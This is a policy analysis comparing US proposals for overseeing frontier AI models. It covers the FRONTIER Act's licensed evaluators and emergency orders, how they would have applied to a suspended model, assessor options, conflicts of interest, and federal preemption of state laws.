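| Who tests? | Private evaluators that Commerce licenses and developers hire | In dispute | Federally funded research centres | Evaluators who need no licence | Independent evaluators assigned to developers |
| Who can restrict a model? | The commerce secretary | The government; details unsettled | Federal agencies, as now | A court, at the government's request | The government, through corrective orders |
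| How long do they have? | No wait before release; emergency orders last up to 45 days, then 90 at a time | Unsettled | The current 30 days, though an assessor adds time | Unclear | Unclear |
| What is published? | Redacted assessments and final orders | Unsettled | Criteria for trusted partners | Unclear | Unclear |
| What appeal exists? | A hearing at Commerce, then federal court | Federal court | Unclear | The government must go to court first | Unclear |
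| What happens to state law? | Federal law displaces rules on frontier-safety reports, audits and incidents | Federal law would override state laws | No change | Federal law overrides some; Anthropic is rewriting the wording | Stronger state laws survive |

### A bill with no test before release

The FRONTIER Act would not make developers wait for a test result. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each of these developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department, to keep assessing whether its safeguards and management were adequate.

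The bill counts them as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property, in one of several listed ways, such as a model helping with a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

The evaluator would report at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its planned fixes, and the evaluator would have another seven to judge whether they were enough. The developer could launch a model at any point in this process. It would have to publish a report on each new model by its release date, as California already requires, and large developers would also have to register with the Commerce Department and pay a fee, but neither the report nor the registration would need official approval.

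A leading developer that released a flagship model every 49 days, the pace in early 2026, would release three or four between six-monthly assessments. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the evaluator to report within seven days if it decides that a new model's abilities invalidate an earlier favourable finding. Commerce could also order an extra assessment after a major change. An evaluator with continuous access might notice a problem before launch, much as British testers did during their long collaboration with OpenAI. Still, a dangerous model could go on sale before any outsider had formally assessed it.

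The bill also leaves the existing tests in place. It doesn't mention CAISI or the 30-day review under Executive Order 14409, so a developer could have to deal with CAISI, the NSA and its own hired evaluator. The June draft gave CAISI a more prominent role, naming it in the title of the opening subtitle, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary*.

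Under the bill, Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have to hire a licensed evaluator within a year of the first suitable one getting its licence. If a new Congress passed the same bill on 1 March 2027 and Commerce used all 180 days, these developers might not need an evaluator until late August 2028.

### Emergency orders, applied to Fable 5

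Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if there was no time. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. After that the secretary would need a written finding to issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding.

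These rules would not necessarily have brought Fable 5 back sooner. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing on the first day, but the secretary would have had 30 days to hold it and decide. Fable 5 was off sale for 19 days, so the suspension could have ended before the hearing. No court could have reviewed the order until it became final, except on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's quickest remedy would have been a request to lift the order, which the secretary must answer within 14 days.

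Anthropic would have gained more from the rules on what an order must contain. The June letter gave no details of the jailbreak. An order under the bill would have had to describe the danger with reasonable precision, name any fix that could remove it and state the conditions for lifting the suspension. If Anthropic had received that information on 12 June, it might have finished its new classifier several days earlier.

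The Amazon jailbreak might not have met the bill's threshold, since officials would have needed to link it to a present or impending catastrophe. The bill excludes risks from information that people can already get from sources other than AI models, so Anthropic's best evidence, that weaker models could write the same exploit, might have helped less than expected. Anthropic would have had to argue instead that Fable 5 added no help beyond what was already public.

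An emergency order could also delay later products. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, it would cover modified versions of the suspended model and any later model trained substantially on its outputs. Developers often use one model's outputs to train the next, so a 90-day order against a flagship model might delay its successor.

### What an outside assessor adds and removes

The Federation of American Scientists would keep Trump's order but add an outside assessor, because it objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and applies it. Developers currently cannot get a second opinion.

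The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to use federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres do long-term research for the government and already have secure facilities, technical staff and defence contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP.

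The federation concedes that this extra step takes time and money. It could still shorten the whole review. Suppose a model now waits 10 days for government testers, who take eight days, and officials then take 12 days to decide, for a total of 30 days. A research centre that could start almost immediately might need three days to set up secure access and eight to test. If officials accepted its report and decided in four days, the review would take 15 days. If they instead ran the full 30-day process after the centre's tests, it would take 41 days.

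The assessor's work therefore has to replace work done by government. Otherwise its reports could be held up until the same few officials review them, as the laboratories' reports were in encryption testing.

An assessor also can't do much about a missing standard, which seems more likely to have delayed GPT-5.6 than a shortage of testers. The FRONTIER Act's standard may be too vague to help, because two competent evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of disaster, and neither could prove the other wrong.

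The type of assessor affects what the test can find. Private evaluators may have excellent researchers but lack the intelligence agencies' knowledge of what attackers can already do. Research centres with cleared staff could use that knowledge, though they could publish less. Senators disagree about which to use. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the Senate talks, insisted in September that developers work with government experts to test models. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other advocacy groups made a request compatible with either type of assessor. They wanted the government to set binding standards, and independent auditors to check models before companies used them internally or released them.

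The federation's other proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each organisation does. This is simpler and might save more time, because a developer could draw up a list of eligible partners before its model was finished instead of waiting, as OpenAI did in June, for officials to consider customers one by one. A hospital that officials turned down could check which criterion it had failed.

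### Evaluators paid by the companies they assess

Letting developers hire their own evaluators shortens the queue, because they can go to whichever one is free, but it also lets them look for a lenient one. Suppose an evaluator earns $30 million a year, $20 million of it from a single developer. If a harsh report lost it that contract, it would lose two-thirds of its income. Only a few developers are large enough to need a licensed evaluator under the FRONTIER Act, so the evaluator would struggle to find a replacement. The problem was more extreme at Boeing, which had influence over the people doing checks for the FAA because they were its own employees.

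The bill's sponsors anticipated this objection. To get a licence, an evaluator would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry. It would also have to report its sources of funding, and its lead assessor would have to certify that it had no conflict of interest. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the evaluators were still independent. Developers would also have to pay for a separate annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and could not make the auditor's fee depend on the audit's findings.

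A fixed fee doesn't remove the pressure, because a dissatisfied developer can hire someone else the following year. The threat of losing a licence may work better. Commerce would have to revoke the licence of an evaluator whose approved models turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix. This would give evaluators a strong reason to report problems. It may also make them list every conceivable fault to protect themselves, and developers would then spend time on trivial repairs.

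The bill protects licensed evaluators from lawsuits over catastrophes, which weakens another source of pressure on them to be careful. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, most organisations might refuse the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But under the bill, a careless evaluator would have little to fear except losing its licence.

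Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, said in comments published by Capitol Releases that the bill's "strong auditing provisions" should inspire confidence. The provisions are stronger than anything in the current voluntary system, but letting developers choose their own evaluators is a serious flaw. Trahan's November revision addresses this by having evaluators assigned.

Letting officials assign evaluators creates an opportunity for political favouritism, because an official could send a friendly company a lenient evaluator and a critic a strict one. Choosing at random from a list of qualified evaluators would avoid this with almost no delay. The evaluators would also need reliable funding that a developer couldn't withdraw, such as fees that all large developers pay into a common fund.

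Research centres would be a better check on AI developers than on officials, because they don't need developers' money but do depend on government sponsors. The federation sees their working relationships with the agencies behind the benchmark as an advantage, and they do help with speed. But a centre that depends on the Defense Department may hesitate to tell the NSA, which is part of that department, that its threshold is wrong.

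### Who could stop a model, and on what grounds

The senators were discussing a broader power than the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working with Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee. According to Stan's account, which draws on Reuters, developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and the federal government could block certain unsafe models. A company could challenge a block in federal court.

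On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) reported a dispute over how far the bill should go, after Maria Cantwell, the committee's lead Democrat, made her concerns public. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

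Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by first showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This power is narrower than the one Anthropic proposed in June, before the Fable 5 order, and safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

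Whether officials can block a model before going to court matters a great deal for both speed and safety. Suppose a court takes 20 days to decide. If officials can block the model first, its developer loses 20 days of sales even if it wins. If officials must go to court first, the model stays on sale for those 20 days even if they are right, unless the judge grants a temporary order. Letting officials block first is safer when they usually act on good evidence, but requiring them to go to court first better protects developers from a repeat of the Fable 5 order.

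The FRONTIER Act would let officials act first by issuing emergency orders. These orders would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department couldn't use export controls for that purpose, and a developer could sue if the department tried.

Officials could get round this by giving a different reason. A commerce secretary might say that an export control was meant to keep a model's technology from foreign spies, and a judge would then have to decide whether the real concern was an imminent catastrophe. The clause would also do little about informal requests like the one OpenAI received in June, because a company that complied to stay on good terms with the White House would be unlikely to sue.

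Developers would at least get a better appeal than they have against an export control. At the hearing, Commerce would have to share the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the order. The secretary would choose the hearing officer, so the hearing wouldn't be independent. A federal court could then overturn a final order if it found the order arbitrary. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days, but the public would see only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift a suspension. A provisional order could therefore run for weeks before the government published anything.

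Before making a formal finding against a model, the secretary would have to apply any relevant testing methods that Commerce had published. If Commerce had published none, this duty would not apply. This might discourage good practice in the government itself, because a secretary who wanted more discretion would have a reason to keep the methods secret.

The bill gives the daily work to a new under secretary for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint without a Senate vote. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the office. The under secretary would write the rules and license evaluators, but the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order even if the under secretary disagreed.

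Trahan's revision would require Senate confirmation for the head of the system. Senators could then question a nominee in public about ties to developers, which would have been a fairer way to deal with the worries about Collin Burns. Confirmation gives an official little protection from being dismissed later, as when Trump dismissed a nuclear commissioner. It can also leave a post empty for months, as happened at the FDA.

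The revision's corrective orders may do more to limit political damage. The July bill lets an evaluator recommend a fix but sets no specific penalty for a developer that rejects it. Officials can step in only when catastrophe is imminent, and then their main tool is to suspend or restrict the model. An order to correct a particular fault would be a milder option. In June, for example, officials might have required a new classifier while Fable 5 stayed on sale. Such orders would also be easier to issue often, so they would need the same written reasons and right of appeal as a suspension.

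### What would happen to state law

The June draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but only for three years. The July bill would displace state laws on fewer subjects, but with no end date. It would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report safety incidents. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier-safety laws as targets. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI.

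The bill would affect launch dates mainly by stopping states from requiring their own pre-release certificate or approval as a safeguard against catastrophe.

The federal bill is in some ways stricter on good practice than what it would replace. Developers would have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. California's law allows 15 days, as did the June draft, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The largest developers would also have to publish a redacted copy of each evaluator's assessment within 30 days of receiving it. But the bill exempts the assessments held by Commerce from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders would have to rely on officials to challenge excessive redactions.

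States would lose the power to write stricter rules but could help enforce the federal ones. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. This gives some protection against an administration that ignores a friendly company's violations. But a state's lawsuit would have to stop if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, so a federal case that ended in a weak settlement could block a stronger state case.

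Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement that the June draft would turn the floor under state legislation into "a federal ceiling", Roll Call reported. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, his group preferred the July version but still objected to its preemption and its lack of a channel for whistleblowers. Trahan's revision moves towards the group's position by keeping stronger state laws. Developers would then have to follow more than one set of rules, but states could still act if a future administration stopped enforcing the federal ones.
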